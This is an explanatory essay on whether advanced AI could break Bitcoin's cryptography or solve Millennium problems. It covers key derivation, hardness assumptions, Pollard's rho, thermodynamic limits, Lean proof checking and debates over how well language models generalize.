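# Whether a powerful AI could break cryptography, open Bitcoin addresses and solve the Millennium problems

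## Keys, addresses, hard problems and proofs

People who argue about the limits of artificial intelligence often ask whether a powerful enough AI could reverse a Bitcoin address or solve a Millennium problem. Bitcoin is a digital currency that no bank or government runs. A network of computers keeps its public ledger, the blockchain, and whoever knows the secret number for an address can spend the coins there. Reversing the address means computing that number from what the ledger shows. The Millennium problems are seven questions in mathematics. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute, a private foundation, offered a million dollars for the solution to each.

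Both newcomers and people who follow cryptography closely ask whether AI could break it. *Using deep learning to crack bitcoin*, a post on a forum for students of machine learning, proposes training a neural network on the blockchain until it can undo SHA-256, one of the scrambling functions Bitcoin relies on. In *Hypothetical scenario; Post AI cryptography?*, the pseudonymous Doge Protocol (2023) asked a mailing list for cryptographers whether anyone could train an AI to find ways to break encryption schemes.

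Three answers are common. Some people say the secret lies among so many possibilities that no intelligence could finish the search. Others say a model trained on human work can only recombine that work, so it will not find an attack that no human has come near. Still others say the search is long only because nobody knows a shortcut, and that better mathematics might supply one.

Bas Westerbaan of the internet company Cloudflare replied to Doge Protocol that designers of cryptography hope that breaking it takes a minimum amount of computation, but they have misjudged that minimum before because they did not know of certain algorithms. He added that if a problem has no solution much faster than the known ones, even a future AI will make no difference. Whether a much faster attack on Bitcoin addresses exists depends on the functions that turn a secret into an address.

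### One coin, from private key to address

Suppose Alice wants someone to pay her one bitcoin. Her wallet program first picks a private key, a random whole number k between 1 and about 1.158 × 10⁷⁷, slightly less than 2²⁵⁶. The number is special only because nobody else can guess it. O'Reilly's *Keys, Addresses*, a textbook chapter for programmers, points out that 256 coin tosses are enough to generate one.

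The program then computes a public key from k using the elliptic curve secp256k1. The curve's points are the pairs (x, y) that satisfy y² = x³ + 7, where all arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by a very large prime. Any two points on the curve have a "sum", which is also a point on the curve. On the ordinary, continuous version of the curve, the line through two points meets the curve at a third point, and the sum is the reflection of that third point in the horizontal axis. Adding a point to itself uses the tangent at that point instead. All Bitcoin users share the same curve and the same starting point G, and the public key is K = k·G, the sum of k copies of G.

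Computing K is quick because the program doubles G repeatedly instead of adding it one copy at a time. It computes 2G, 4G, 8G and so on, then adds up the multiples it needs. Even for a 256-bit number, this takes only a few hundred operations.

Take a toy version of the curve that uses the prime 17 in place of the large one. Starting from G = (15, 13), doubling three times gives (2, 10), (12, 1) and (1, 12), which are 2G, 4G and 8G. The points follow no visible order, so someone who sees only (1, 12) cannot tell from its position that the multiplier was 8. They could still find it by listing every point, because the toy curve has only 18 (counting a "point at infinity" that acts as zero), but secp256k1 has too many points for anyone to list.

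Going back from K to k is the discrete logarithm problem, and Bitcoin's security requires that it be infeasible. O'Reilly overstates the difficulty by calling the reversal impossible, and as hard as trying every value of k. K completely determines k, and mathematicians have known since the 1970s how to find it in roughly the square root of the number of possible keys, which here means about 2¹²⁸ steps. That is still an enormous number, but it applies only to the best known method.

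Next the program shortens the public key with two hash functions. SHA-256 turns K into a string of 256 bits, and RIPEMD-160 turns that string into one of 160 bits. Both run in a tiny fraction of a second. An attacker who has only the 160 bits must find a private key whose public key produces them. On average, about 2⁹⁶ private keys lead to each hash, and any of them would open Alice's address. Still, each random guess has only one chance in 2¹⁶⁰ of success.

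The last link offers no protection, and its designers intended none. The program adds a version number and a checksum that catches typing errors to the 160-bit hash, then writes the result in an alphabet of 58 characters that leaves out easily confused ones such as the zero and the capital O. This produces an address such as 1J7mdg5rbQyUHENYdx39WVWK7fsLpEoXZy, which anyone can decode back to the hash.

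Alice gives out the address and receives her coin. When she later spends it, she publishes her public key and a signature made with her private key. The other computers check that the public key hashes to the address and that the signature is valid for that key. Neither check reveals k. But K is now public, so only the difficulty of the discrete logarithm problem protects any coins that remain at the address. Some other types of address show the public key from the start.

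### What makes a problem hard

Nobody has proved that the discrete logarithm problem on secp256k1 is hard or that SHA-256 resists reversal. Each is a hardness assumption, a belief that no fast method exists, based mostly on the failure of capable people to find one.

People disagree about how much weight such failure deserves. Pebblebed's *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, an essay from an investment firm, treats hardness as a limit on any solver, because complexity theory classifies problems by every possible method of solution, including methods no one has thought of. The theory does aim to do this, but no one has yet proved that the problems cryptographers use are hard. AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (2026) stresses the missing proofs and concludes that someone could discover an algorithm tomorrow that breaks today's encryption.

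Cryptographers measure the difficulty of an attack in bits. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in its glossary entry *security strength*, defines a system as having n-bit security if breaking it takes about 2ⁿ basic operations. Each added bit doubles the work. A 10-bit secret has 1,024 possible values, an 11-bit secret has 2,048, and a 20-bit secret has about a million. A computer that tries a billion values a second can try every value of a 40-bit secret in about 18 minutes, but would need more than 36 years for 60 bits. A million such computers would need 38 years for 80 bits, a level NIST no longer considers sufficient.

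A key's length and its level of security are different quantities. In the table in *Security Level*, part of the documentation for the Crypto++ programming library, three keys of very different lengths all give 128-bit security. They are a 128-bit key for AES, the standard cipher for bulk data; a 256-bit key on an elliptic curve such as Bitcoin's; and a 3,072-bit key for RSA, an older system whose security depends on the difficulty of splitting a large number into its prime factors.

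These lengths differ because the best known attacks differ. No known attack on AES is much better than trying the keys. The best known attack on a well-chosen elliptic curve is the square-root search, which uses only the rule for combining two elements and so works just as well on any other system of the same size that has such a rule. Both attacks are generic, meaning that they ignore the special structure of their target. RSA needs its long keys because mathematicians have found structural attacks on it, which are methods of factoring that exploit facts about whole numbers.

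*Bitcoin Wallets Under Siege From ‘Large Collider’ Attack* (Roberts, 2017) describes a group that attempted a generic attack on Bitcoin, using a distributed network of computers to guess private keys. Designers can make such guessing much harder by using longer keys. Gavin Andresen (2010), then one of Bitcoin's main developers, wrote that its signatures and hashes would stay safe even if computers became a billion times faster.

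A long key is a poor defence against a good structural attack. SIKE, an encryption scheme designed to withstand even quantum computers, had passed the early stages of a NIST competition when researchers found a weakness in its mathematics in 2022. According to AI Frontiers, a standard PC could then break it in an hour. The public-key half of Alice's chain is also more exposed than the hash half, according to the same essay. Public-key systems need operations with a rich mathematical structure, and only a few suitable ones are known. Functions that just scramble their input, as hash functions do, are easy to invent in many varieties, and it would be surprising if one trick broke them all.

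The attack on SIKE was a practical break, meaning that someone can carry it out on existing hardware. Cryptographers also use the word "break" for much weaker results. If someone found a way to recover keys from a 128-bit system in 2¹¹⁵ steps, the attack would be about eight thousand times faster than any known before, but still far too slow to run. Nobody could use such a theoretical break to steal coins, but it would give cryptographers reason to trust the system less and to look for further improvements to the attack.

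### The seven Millennium problems

The Clay institute announced its prizes in Paris on 24 May 2000. As Clay Mathematics Institute's *The Millennium Prize Problems* recounts, its advisers chose classic questions that had resisted solution for many years, and one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, had already stood on the list of 23 problems that David Hilbert discussed in 1900. Carlson, Jaffe and Wiles edited the volume that contains the official descriptions and the prize rules. In brief, the seven are these:

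- **Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture:** the number of solutions that an elliptic curve has modulo each prime reveals how large its supply of solutions in fractions is.
- **Hodge conjecture:** for shapes that polynomial equations define, certain features of the overall form come from smaller shapes that polynomial equations also define.
- **Navier–Stokes problem:** do the equations for the flow of fluids such as water always have smooth solutions in three dimensions, or can a flow break down?
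- **P versus NP:** if a computer can quickly check a solution to a problem, can it also quickly find one?
- **Poincaré conjecture:** a finite three-dimensional space without edges, in which every loop can shrink to a point, is a sphere in the topological sense.
- **Riemann hypothesis:** all the "non-obvious" zeros of a function called zeta have real part 1/2, which limits how far the prime numbers stray from their average distribution.
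- **Yang–Mills existence and mass gap:** the quantum version of the equations behind modern particle physics makes mathematical sense, and its lightest particle has a mass above zero.

Grigori Perelman proved the Poincaré conjecture, one of the Millennium problems, in 2002 and 2003, and AI Frontiers counts the Navier–Stokes problem among those that AI has solved.

Of the Millennium problems, P versus NP is the most closely related to keys. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution that fast. The Clay Mathematics Institute gives the example of a traveller who must visit N cities without entering any city twice. Checking a proposed route is quick, but finding one may take much longer. Every problem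 in P is also in NP, and the open question is whether the two classes are the same.

Recovering a private key is also a problem whose answers are easy to check, since anyone can multiply a proposed k by G and compare the result with K. This is also why cryptographers have to work with assumptions. A proof that some function is easy to compute and hard to reverse, in the sense that cryptography needs, would also prove that P and NP differ. But a proof that P and NP differ would not by itself show that the discrete logarithm problem is hard, because nobody has shown that it is among the hardest problems in NP.

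### What Lean checks

When an AI produces a proof hundreds of pages long, experts may need months to read it. Lean, a programming language for mathematics, makes checking faster. A person or an AI writes the theorem and every step of the proof as code, and a small program called the kernel checks whether each step follows from the definitions, axioms and earlier theorems. If any step fails, the kernel rejects the proof, regardless of who wrote it or how persuasive it looks.

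The kernel cannot check whether the theorem is the one that people had in mind, as Lean's developers say explicitly in the manual. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026), in *A small cautionary tale with autoformalization*, gives an example from a project on prime numbers. An AI coding assistant translated an inequality containing n^(3/2) into Lean. But division of whole numbers in Lean drops the remainder, so 3/2 became 1 and the term became n. AlphaProof, a theorem-proving system from Google DeepMind, promptly proved the wrong inequality. Tao remarks that a person would notice when a statement is suspiciously easy to prove, but such tools may not flag it. He also expected people on the project to catch the error eventually, when someone tried to use the result.

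An author can also add the conclusion as an extra axiom, or leave a gap marked with the keyword "sorry", which tells Lean to accept a step without proof for now. A simple command lists every axiom a theorem depends on, and the Lean community's guide *Did you prove it?* requires a proof to use only the standard ones. For unreviewed proofs, including those written by an AI, Lean's developers recommend a stricter procedure. A trusted person writes the statement, without its proof, in a separate file, and a tool called comparator uses several independently written kernels to check whether the submitted code proves exactly that statement.

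The precaution is justified because a kernel is software too. The release notes of Lean (2026) describe a bug that Patrick Hulin found in July with the help of the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol. A malicious program could have used it to make the kernel accept a proof of any statement. The developers fixed the bug, and the comparator procedure was never vulnerable to it.

In *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, Jason Rute (2025) urged Lean users to agree on formal statements of open problems before anyone submits a proof. In the discussion that followed, Timothy Chow observed that this is much more manageable for a well-known conjecture than for a lemma in a preprint, and Elliot Glazer thought that mathematicians had by then thoroughly examined Lean's version of the Riemann hypothesis. If a proof of an agreed statement uses only the standard axioms and passes checks by several kernels,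 there is little doubt that it is correct.

### A proof and a feasible computation

Solving a Millennium problem and opening a Bitcoin address are different kinds of task. A solution to a Millennium problem is a finite text with no deadline, and once somebody finds it, the problem is settled for good. A thief who wants Alice's coin must find a particular number while the coin is still at the address. Even a perfect understanding of the curve would not be enough, because a computer must still carry out every step of the attack, and insight helps only by reducing the number of steps.

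A proof can provide a method that is fast in theory but useless to a thief. Suppose a mathematician proved that P equals NP by describing an algorithm that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps on an input of n bits. The proof would solve a Millennium problem and earn a million dollars, but for n = 256 the algorithm would take 2⁸⁰⁰ steps, far more than trying all of the roughly 2²⁵⁶ private keys.

An AI could also find a weakness specific to secp256k1 and use it to empty addresses without resolving P versus NP. P versus NP concerns how the work grows as inputs get longer, while secp256k1 is a single curve of a single size. Confirming the attack wouldn't require Lean, because anyone could quickly multiply the recovered number by G and check whether the result is Alice's public key.

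## The view that the arithmetic defeats any intelligence

Many people who know cryptography argue from arithmetic that opening a Bitcoin address would take more steps than any machine could carry out, however clever the attacker. They conclude that even a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human, could not find a random 256-bit number.

Essayists have made similar arguments about superintelligence in general. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* argues from chaos theory that even an arbitrarily intelligent forecaster cannot predict the outcome of chaotic motion, because quantum effects make small uncertainties unavoidable and the motion magnifies them. Raye's *Universal Limits on Intelligence* argues from complexity theory that if P and NP differ, this "holds for every possible reasoner". The argument from chaos does not apply to private keys, because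 it concerns missing information. A public key completely determines its private key, so the only obstacle to finding the private key is the amount of computation required.

### Three searches

The Bitcoin network is a convenient yardstick. Its miners compete to add blocks to the ledger by computing SHA-256 hashes until one falls below a target. Cook (2026), in *Exahash, Zettahash, Yottahash*, puts the network's total rate at about one zettahash, or 10²¹ hashes, per second. BTC Mining Markets' *Bitcoin Difficulty +7.61% at Block 977,760* (2026) gives an average of 1.038 × 10²¹ for 14 to 27 November 2026. That is roughly 2⁷⁰ hashes per second, or 3.3 × 10²⁸ a year.

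Suppose these machines could carry out one step of an attack in the time they now take to compute one hash. This assumption favors the attacker, because a step on the elliptic curve takes more work than a hash, and mining chips can only compute hashes.

| Task | Average number of steps | Time at the network's present rate |
|---|---|---|
| Guess one particular private key | 2²⁵⁵ | 1.8 × 10⁴⁸ years |
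| Find any private key that matches an address | 2¹⁶⁰ | 4.5 × 10¹⁹ years |
| Recover a private key from its public key | 1.25 × 2¹²⁸ | 1.3 × 10¹⁰ years |

No thief would attempt the first task, though it is the one people usually quote. Finding a match for an address takes much less time because about 2⁹⁶ private keys fit each address, but it would still take about three billion times the age of the universe. Attacking many addresses at once shortens the search only in proportion to their number, so a thief who would accept the coins at any of a hundred million addresses would still wait some 450 billion years.

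Recovering a private key from its public key would take about 13 billion years, slightly less than the age of the universe. A network a billion times faster would need 13 years. This attack takes far less computation than the other two, but it works only where the owner's public key is already visible.

### Pollard's rho method

The usual way to carry out the attack is a method that the mathematician John Pollard published in 1978. Andrew Sutherland's MIT lecture notes, *The discrete logarithm problem* (2023), explain it in detail. The attacker wanders from point to point on the curve until they land on the same point twice, rather than testing private keys one by one.

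A small curve is enough to show this. It uses Bitcoin's equation, y² = x³ + 7, but with remainders taken after division by 43, and it has 31 points, counting the point at infinity. The number 31 is prime, as is the number of points on secp256k1, which prevents the attacker from splitting the problem into smaller ones. Let G be (2, 12) and let Alice's public key K be (40, 18). The attacker wants the number k for which K = k·G.

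The attacker starts at G and chooses each move by dividing the x-coordinate of the current point by 3. A remainder of 0 means adding G, 1 means adding K, and 2 means doubling the point. The attacker also tracks how many copies of G and K have gone into each point.

| Current point | Tally | Remainder of x | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 12) | G | 2 | double |
| (7, 7) | 2G | 1 | add K |
| (20, 3) | 2G + K | 2 | double |
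| (13, 21) | 4G + 2K | 1 | add K |
| (7, 7) | 4G + 3K | | stop |

The walk has come back to (7, 7) with a different tally, so 2G and 4G + 3K are the same point, and 3K = −2G. On this curve 31 copies of G add up to zero, so −2G equals 29G, and 3k must leave a remainder of 29 when divided by 31. The only private key k that fits is 20, since 3 × 20 = 60 = 31 + 29.

If the attacker kept going, the walk would keep repeating the same three points, because each move depends only on the current point. A tail that runs into a loop looks like the Greek letter ρ (rho), which gives the method its name.

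The repeat comes early for the same reason that two people in a group of 23 are likely to share a birthday. A walk of s steps contains about s²/2 pairs of points, and on a curve with N points each pair has about one chance in N of matching. A match therefore becomes likely once s is near the square root of N. The MIT notes prove that a random walk takes √(πN/2) steps on average. That is about 7 steps for the small curve, where the example was lucky to need only 4, and about 4.3 × 10³⁸ for secp256k1.

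The attacker doesn't have to store all of those points, which would be infeasible. Each machine reports only the points with some rare feature, such as an x-coordinate that ends in a long run of zeros, and a central server looks for matches among them. With this method, a thousand machines finish about a thousand times faster than one.

### The energy bill

The cryptographer Bruce Schneier gave the best-known version of the argument from physics in his 1996 textbook *Applied Cryptography*. He quoted it in full in *The Doghouse* (Schneier, 2009) to mock a company selling a cipher with a 49,152-bit key.

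Schneier argues from thermodynamics that recording one bit by changing the state of a physical system takes at least kT of energy, where T is the absolute temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. He sets T at 3.2 kelvin, roughly the temperature of empty space, because a colder computer would need a refrigerator that uses energy of its own. Each change takes 4.4 × 10⁻²³ joules. The sun puts out about 1.21 × 10³⁴ joules a year, enough for 2.7 × 10⁵⁶ changes, which would run a 187-bit counter through all its values. The energy of a typical supernova, leaving out neutrinos, would do the same for a 219-bit counter. Schneier concludes that nobody will search through 256-bit keys until computers are "built from something other than matter".

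Landauer's limit, named after Rolf Landauer, gives the exact form of this minimum. Erasing a bit takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, or about 0.69 kT. At the modern value of 2.7 kelvin for empty space, counting to 2²⁵⁶ would take 3 × 10⁵⁴ joules, which the sun would need about 2.5 × 10²⁰ years to supply. An attacker who could turn matter entirely into energy would have to use up some 17 million suns just to count, without testing any keys. Schneier's phrase about matter is a little overstated, since the universe has more than 17 million suns, but converting our entire sun into energy would still not be enough to finish the count.

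Landauer's limit applies to erasing information. Goldberg (2001), in *Re: septillion operations per second*, objected to Schneier's argument on this ground and pointed to reversible computing, which in principle never erases anything. No one has built a reversible computer of any useful size, and such a machine would still have to take every step. But the objection means that Schneier's figures are not a minimum for every possible computer.

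The limit is also much weaker against a search of 2¹²⁸ steps. At room temperature, erasing a bit takes about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so 2¹²⁸ single-bit operations need only about 10¹⁸ joules, or 270 terawatt-hours, which is less than 1 per cent of the electricity the world generates in a year. Even 2¹⁶⁰ single-bit operations, one for each guess at an address, would need no more energy than the sun puts out in eleven seconds.

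Real machines are nowhere near this efficient, and a real step involves far more than one bit. A good mining machine uses around 10⁻¹¹ joules per hash, more than three billion times Landauer's limit for a single bit. At that rate, 2¹²⁸ steps would take over 3 × 10²⁷ joules, which is more than five million years of humanity's present energy use, or about nine seconds of the sun's output. An attacker could not obtain enough energy to recover a private key from a public key this way, although no law of physics forbids the attack.

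Popular accounts tend to blur this difference. Coding Horror's *brute force key attacks are for dummies* repeats an illustration that it credits to the cryptographer Burt Kaliski, in which computers the size of sand grains cover the Earth to a depth of one metre and each tests a key in the time light takes to cross it. The article gives the average time to find a 128-bit key as 1,000 years, but with grains a millimetre wide it would be about 20 minutes, because there would be about 5 × 10²³ computers, each testing 3 × 10¹¹ keys a second. Nobody can build such a layer of computers, but the illustration makes 2¹²⁸ look far closer to a physical limit than it is.

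### Could a stranger machine avoid the search?

Someone might hope that a superintelligence would invent a kind of computer that avoids the search altogether. In *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality* (2005), Aaronson reviewed the candidates, asking whether anything in nature could quickly solve the NP-complete problems, the hardest problems in NP.

One candidate was soap. According to computer-science folklore, if you dip two glass plates joined by pegs into soapy water, the film settles into the shortest network that connects the pegs. That network is very hard to compute when there are many pegs. Aaronson bought the plates and tried it. With three or four pegs, the film usually but not always formed the shortest network, and sometimes it failed to connect all the pegs. Another proposal is to leave a computer running on Earth and fly away at close to the speed of light, so that far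 more time passes for the computer than for the traveller. But the fuel needed for the trip grows as fast as the computing time it saves.

Quantum computers can search faster, but the speedup is limited. If the only way to learn anything about a candidate is to test it, a quantum computer needs at least about √N tests to find one marked item among N. This minimum is proven, and Grover's algorithm achieves it. A search for a key that matches an address would fall from 2¹⁶⁰ steps to about 2⁸⁰ quantum steps, and a search through all private keys from 2²⁵⁶ to 2¹²⁸.

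Most of the proposals in Aaronson's survey treat the problem as a black box that accepts or rejects candidate solutions and reveals nothing else. He suggests splitting the belief that the problem is hard into two parts. The first, about physics, is that no physical process gives an exponential speed-up for black-box search. The second is mathematical and includes the conjecture that P and NP differ, which someone could refute with pencil and paper, so an AI that refuted it would not violate any law of nature.

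Aaronson thinks a fast way to invert one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse, would be "an almost metaphysical breakthrough", but he does not say the same of every problem that cryptographers use. In his informal map of complexity, a wide gap separates "structured" from "unstructured" problems, and he uses this gap to explain why he does not assume that factoring is physically intractable. The discrete logarithm problem seems to belong with factoring, since a quantum computer could solve both quickly. His argument therefore gives more reason to think the hash in Alice's address is secure than to think her public key is.

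### Shoup's bound

For public keys, a theorem supports the arithmetic view. In *Lower Bounds for Discrete Logarithms and Related Problems*, Shoup (1997) proved that no generic attack can do much better than Pollard's. A generic attack can add points, subtract them and check whether two are equal, but otherwise treats every point as a meaningless label.

The proof uses the same tallies as the walk on the small curve. Every point the attacker computes is a known number of copies of G plus a known number of copies of K. Two different tallies can give the same point for at most one value of k, so each pair of points tests at most one possible private key. With s points, the attacker tests at most about s²/2 keys out of N. An attacker who stops after 2¹⁰⁰ steps has less than one chance in 2⁵⁷ of having the right answer, according to the version of the bound in the MIT notes.

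The bound applies to any intelligence, because it holds even if the attacker chooses each addition perfectly and does unlimited other computing. No AI will ever find a generic attack that recovers Bitcoin keys in, say, 2⁹⁰ additions on an ordinary computer.

But an attacker need not treat points as labels. The MIT notes give a simple case in which looking inside the labels makes the problem easy. The system is the whole numbers from 0 to 100, added with remainders after division by 101, and the problem is to find how many copies of 3 add up to 37. Like any system with a prime number of elements, this one is as hard as possible for a generic attacker. But an attacker who uses the fact that the labels are numbers can divide 37 by 3. The inverse of 3 is 34, because 3 × 34 = 102, which leaves a remainder of 1. Multiplying 34 by 37 leaves a remainder of 46, which is the answer. The same division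 takes almost no time even for numbers thousands of digits long.

Shoup wrote that his results have "no bearing" on methods of this kind. He noted that doing substantially better on an elliptic curve requires exploiting how the points are written. According to the MIT notes, nobody had done so by 2023 for curves over prime fields, the family that includes Bitcoin's curve, secp256k1. The extra symmetries of Bitcoin's curve speed up an attack by a factor of less than three.

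### What people have actually broken

The public records show how much difference structure makes. The MIT notes list three computations on elliptic curves, all by Pollard's method:

- In 2009, a cluster of 200 PlayStation 3 consoles solved a 112-bit problem in 180 days.
- In 2016, a group using up to 576 programmable chips solved a 117-bit problem in about 200 days.
- In 2017, a 114-bit problem over a prime field took the equivalent of 81 days on 2,000 processor cores.

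A public challenge at 131 bits was still unsolved in 2026. In 2020 two programmers recovered a private key on secp256k1 itself, but they knew in advance that it lay in a 114-bit range. Recovering a full-size key would take about 8 × 10²⁰ times as many steps as the 117-bit problem.

Factoring records involve numbers with many more bits. UC San Diego's *New Record Set for Cracking Encryption Keys* describes how a team that included the university's researchers factored a 795-bit number in 2019 and solved a discrete logarithm of the same size among ordinary whole numbers. The two computations together took about 35 million hours of computer time. Because of better algorithms, they needed much less computing than earlier records had suggested. Researchers then factored an 829-bit number in February 2020. They could handle such long numbers because factoring has structural attacks.

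Quantum computers can attack elliptic curves with Shor's algorithm, which works with many combinations of points at once, so Shoup's bound does not apply to it. Häner, Tripier and colleagues (2026), in *Computing 256-bit elliptic curve discrete logarithms in 26 days*, estimate that a machine with 20,000 qubits, the quantum counterpart of bits, could recover a key on secp256k1 in 26 days. So far, their machine is only a design. The largest public demonstration reported in The Quantum Insider's *15-Bit ECC Key Broken on Quantum Hardware Wins Q-Day Prize* (2026) recovered a key from 32,767 possibilities, which a laptop could check in an instant.

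### A cipher that no computation can break

The arithmetic view holds for one well-known cipher, the one-time pad, without any assumption about what an attacker might discover. The sender and receiver share a random key as long as the message, use it once and then destroy it. To encrypt a five-letter word, the sender shifts each letter along the alphabet by a separate random amount from 0 to 25.

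An attacker with unlimited computing power could try all 26⁵ keys, about 11.9 million, and would get every possible five-letter string exactly once. The list would include both MARCH and APRIL, and the attacker would find no reason in the encrypted text to favour one over the other. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, proved in the 1940s that the encrypted text reveals nothing about the message except its length.

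Bitcoin cannot have security of this kind. Strangers must be able to check Alice's signature against her public key, so a thief can use the same check to test a guess. An attacker with unlimited time would therefore eventually succeed. Her coins are safe only as long as every method of finding a working key takes too many steps.

### The premise about searching

All the large numbers in this argument rest on the assumption that the attacker must search. Schneier acknowledged this when he reprinted his calculations, remarking that "Public keys are different, of course" and that the whole point of analysing ciphers is to find shortcuts past brute force. For secp256k1, Shoup's theorem narrows this assumption to one that nobody can make use of the coordinates of the points. That assumption and the hardness assumption behind the address hashes are both unproved.

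Complexity theory does not fill this gap. As the forum post *10 quick takes about AGI* points out, a solver may exploit some regularity in one particular case, such as Bitcoin's curve, even if no fast method works for every case. Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, adds that complexity arguments neglect constant factors, which are speedups by a fixed multiple. But even a large constant speedup is not enough for Bitcoin keys, since an attack a million times faster than Pollard's would still take today's network 13,000 years.

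A thief needs an attack with a much smaller exponent. If someone found a structural attack on secp256k1 that took 2⁸⁰ steps, machines as fast as the present Bitcoin network could recover a private key in about 20 minutes.

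## The view that a trained model cannot leave its training data

Nobody has published a structural attack on secp256k1, so no AI can have read one. Many people conclude that no AI will find one either. Developers train a language model on a vast collection of human text, mainly by making it predict the next word. The text about recovering Bitcoin keys consists largely of explanations of why nobody can do it and fraudulent offers to do it. They argue that a model that continues text in the most likely way will produce more of both.

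### Form without meaning

The best-known phrase for this doubt, "stochastic parrot", comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021). The paper describes a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, guided by probabilities and without reference to meaning. It argues that language pairs forms with meanings, and that because the training text contains only the forms, a model can learn which forms go together but has no access to what they are about. On this account, readers find the output coherent because they habitually read an intention into words.

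The paper dealt with models such as BERT and GPT-3 and was mainly concerned with bias and misuse. Its argument is hard to apply to mathematics, because a formal proof consists entirely of form. Lean's kernel can check a proof about prime numbers without understanding what a prime number is. Every Lean proof also recombines a small set of axioms and rules. If a proof has 50 steps and each step allows 20 choices, there are about 10⁶⁵ possible sequences, and the difficulty is finding one that works. A model limited to recombination could still find a proof that nobody has written.

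Training has also changed since 2021. Developers now also use reinforcement learning, in which they give a model problems with checkable answers and adjust it to favour the reasoning that led to correct ones. The model learns from its own attempts, including some that resemble nothing in its training text.

Sceptics reply that this may only make a model quicker to produce answers it could already have produced. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple found some support for this view in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025). On MATH-500, a standard set of mathematics problems, ordinary models did about as well as "reasoning" models, which write out long working before they answer, when both could write the same amount. The reasoning models did better on two newer sets of questions, from the 2024 and 2025 editions of an American school competition. But the models scored lower on the 2025 edition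 than on the 2024 one, although human contestants had found the 2025 edition easier. One explanation is that some of the 2024 questions had leaked into the training data.

### Skill and generalization

François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) put the doubt in a testable form by separating skill at a task from the ability to acquire new skills. A developer can give a program almost any level of skill at chess by supplying enough data or built-in knowledge, so that skill is weak evidence of how well the program would handle a different game. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills, given what it knew beforehand and how much practice it had. *On a measure of intelligence*, a 2024 dialogue about this definition, quotes him as calling intelligence a process and skill its output.

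According to this view, the strictest tests use situations that neither the system nor its developers have met, such as a structural attack on Bitcoin's curve. An AI may pass every cryptography exam only because its training covered the material thoroughly.

Chollet's ARC puzzles put this into practice. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. For years the results supported the sceptics. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the technical report on a competition using the second version of the puzzles, gives the winning score as 24 per cent. According to the report, AI reasoning was still confined to areas that the training data covered well.

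*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winner scored 91.25 per cent a year later. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another entry, which scored 87.22 on the public leaderboard using an openly available model without internet access. Several copies of the model wrote programs to carry out possible transformations and tested them on the examples, and another program inspected and revised their answers.

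The third version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small games with no stated rules or goal. A player has to experiment, and the score depends on how few actions the player needs compared with a person new to the game. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best verified score was 0.51 per cent in March 2026 and 7.78 per cent in July. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved the July score. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) points out that this model had already settled a long-open conjecture about networks. Much of the model's difficulty with the games came from memory, and its score tripled when OpenAI let it keep its earlier reasoning and compress it as the game went on.

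In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent when it could carry forward only its own notes, and 99.9 per cent when it could keep its reasoning, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of the levels. It wrote down the mechanics of each unfamiliar game as logical rules and made up a shorthand for planning moves.

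These scores rule out the simplest version of the view, that a model can only repeat solutions it has seen, but they are weaker evidence that a model can invent new ones. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that such a benchmark may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle. The designers of each game also knew that it had a short set of rules that people could discover, whereas nobody knows whether secp256k1 has a weakness. The organisers plan a fourth version for 2027, which Faisal describes as a test of creating new ideas instead of applying known ones.

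### The dispute over the Tower of Hanoi

Shojaee and colleagues tested models on puzzles whose difficulty they could increase gradually. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The researchers ran each puzzle 25 times at each size on models that included o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. At about eight disks, or 255 moves, accuracy collapsed towards zero. Around that point the models also began to write less working, though they were well below their output limit. Giving them the algorithm in the question made no difference.

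Shojaee and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but failed at a river-crossing puzzle with three pairs of people, which takes only 11. They suggested that the web contains few worked examples of the larger river crossings, so few would have been in the models' training data.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by the AI model Claude Opus, found a serious mistake in the Apple team's study. The river crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, yet the team marked models wrong for failing to solve it. Lawsen also asked several models for a program that prints the moves for 15 disks, and they usually wrote a correct one, though he ran only a few trials. He concluded that the models understood the puzzle and had merely declined to write out thousands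 of moves. But by his own estimate, the Apple team's output limit left room for the moves for 12 disks, so the limit cannot explain failures at eight.

In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the impossible crossings and the tallest towers. They noted that the first wrong move in the eight-disk puzzle typically came at around move 40. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, and it still failed at about eight disks. The same model easily solved river crossings with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which counts against the idea that a puzzle's size alone makes such models fail. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, another 2025 study, let models make one move at a time and see the result, but their performance still collapsed.

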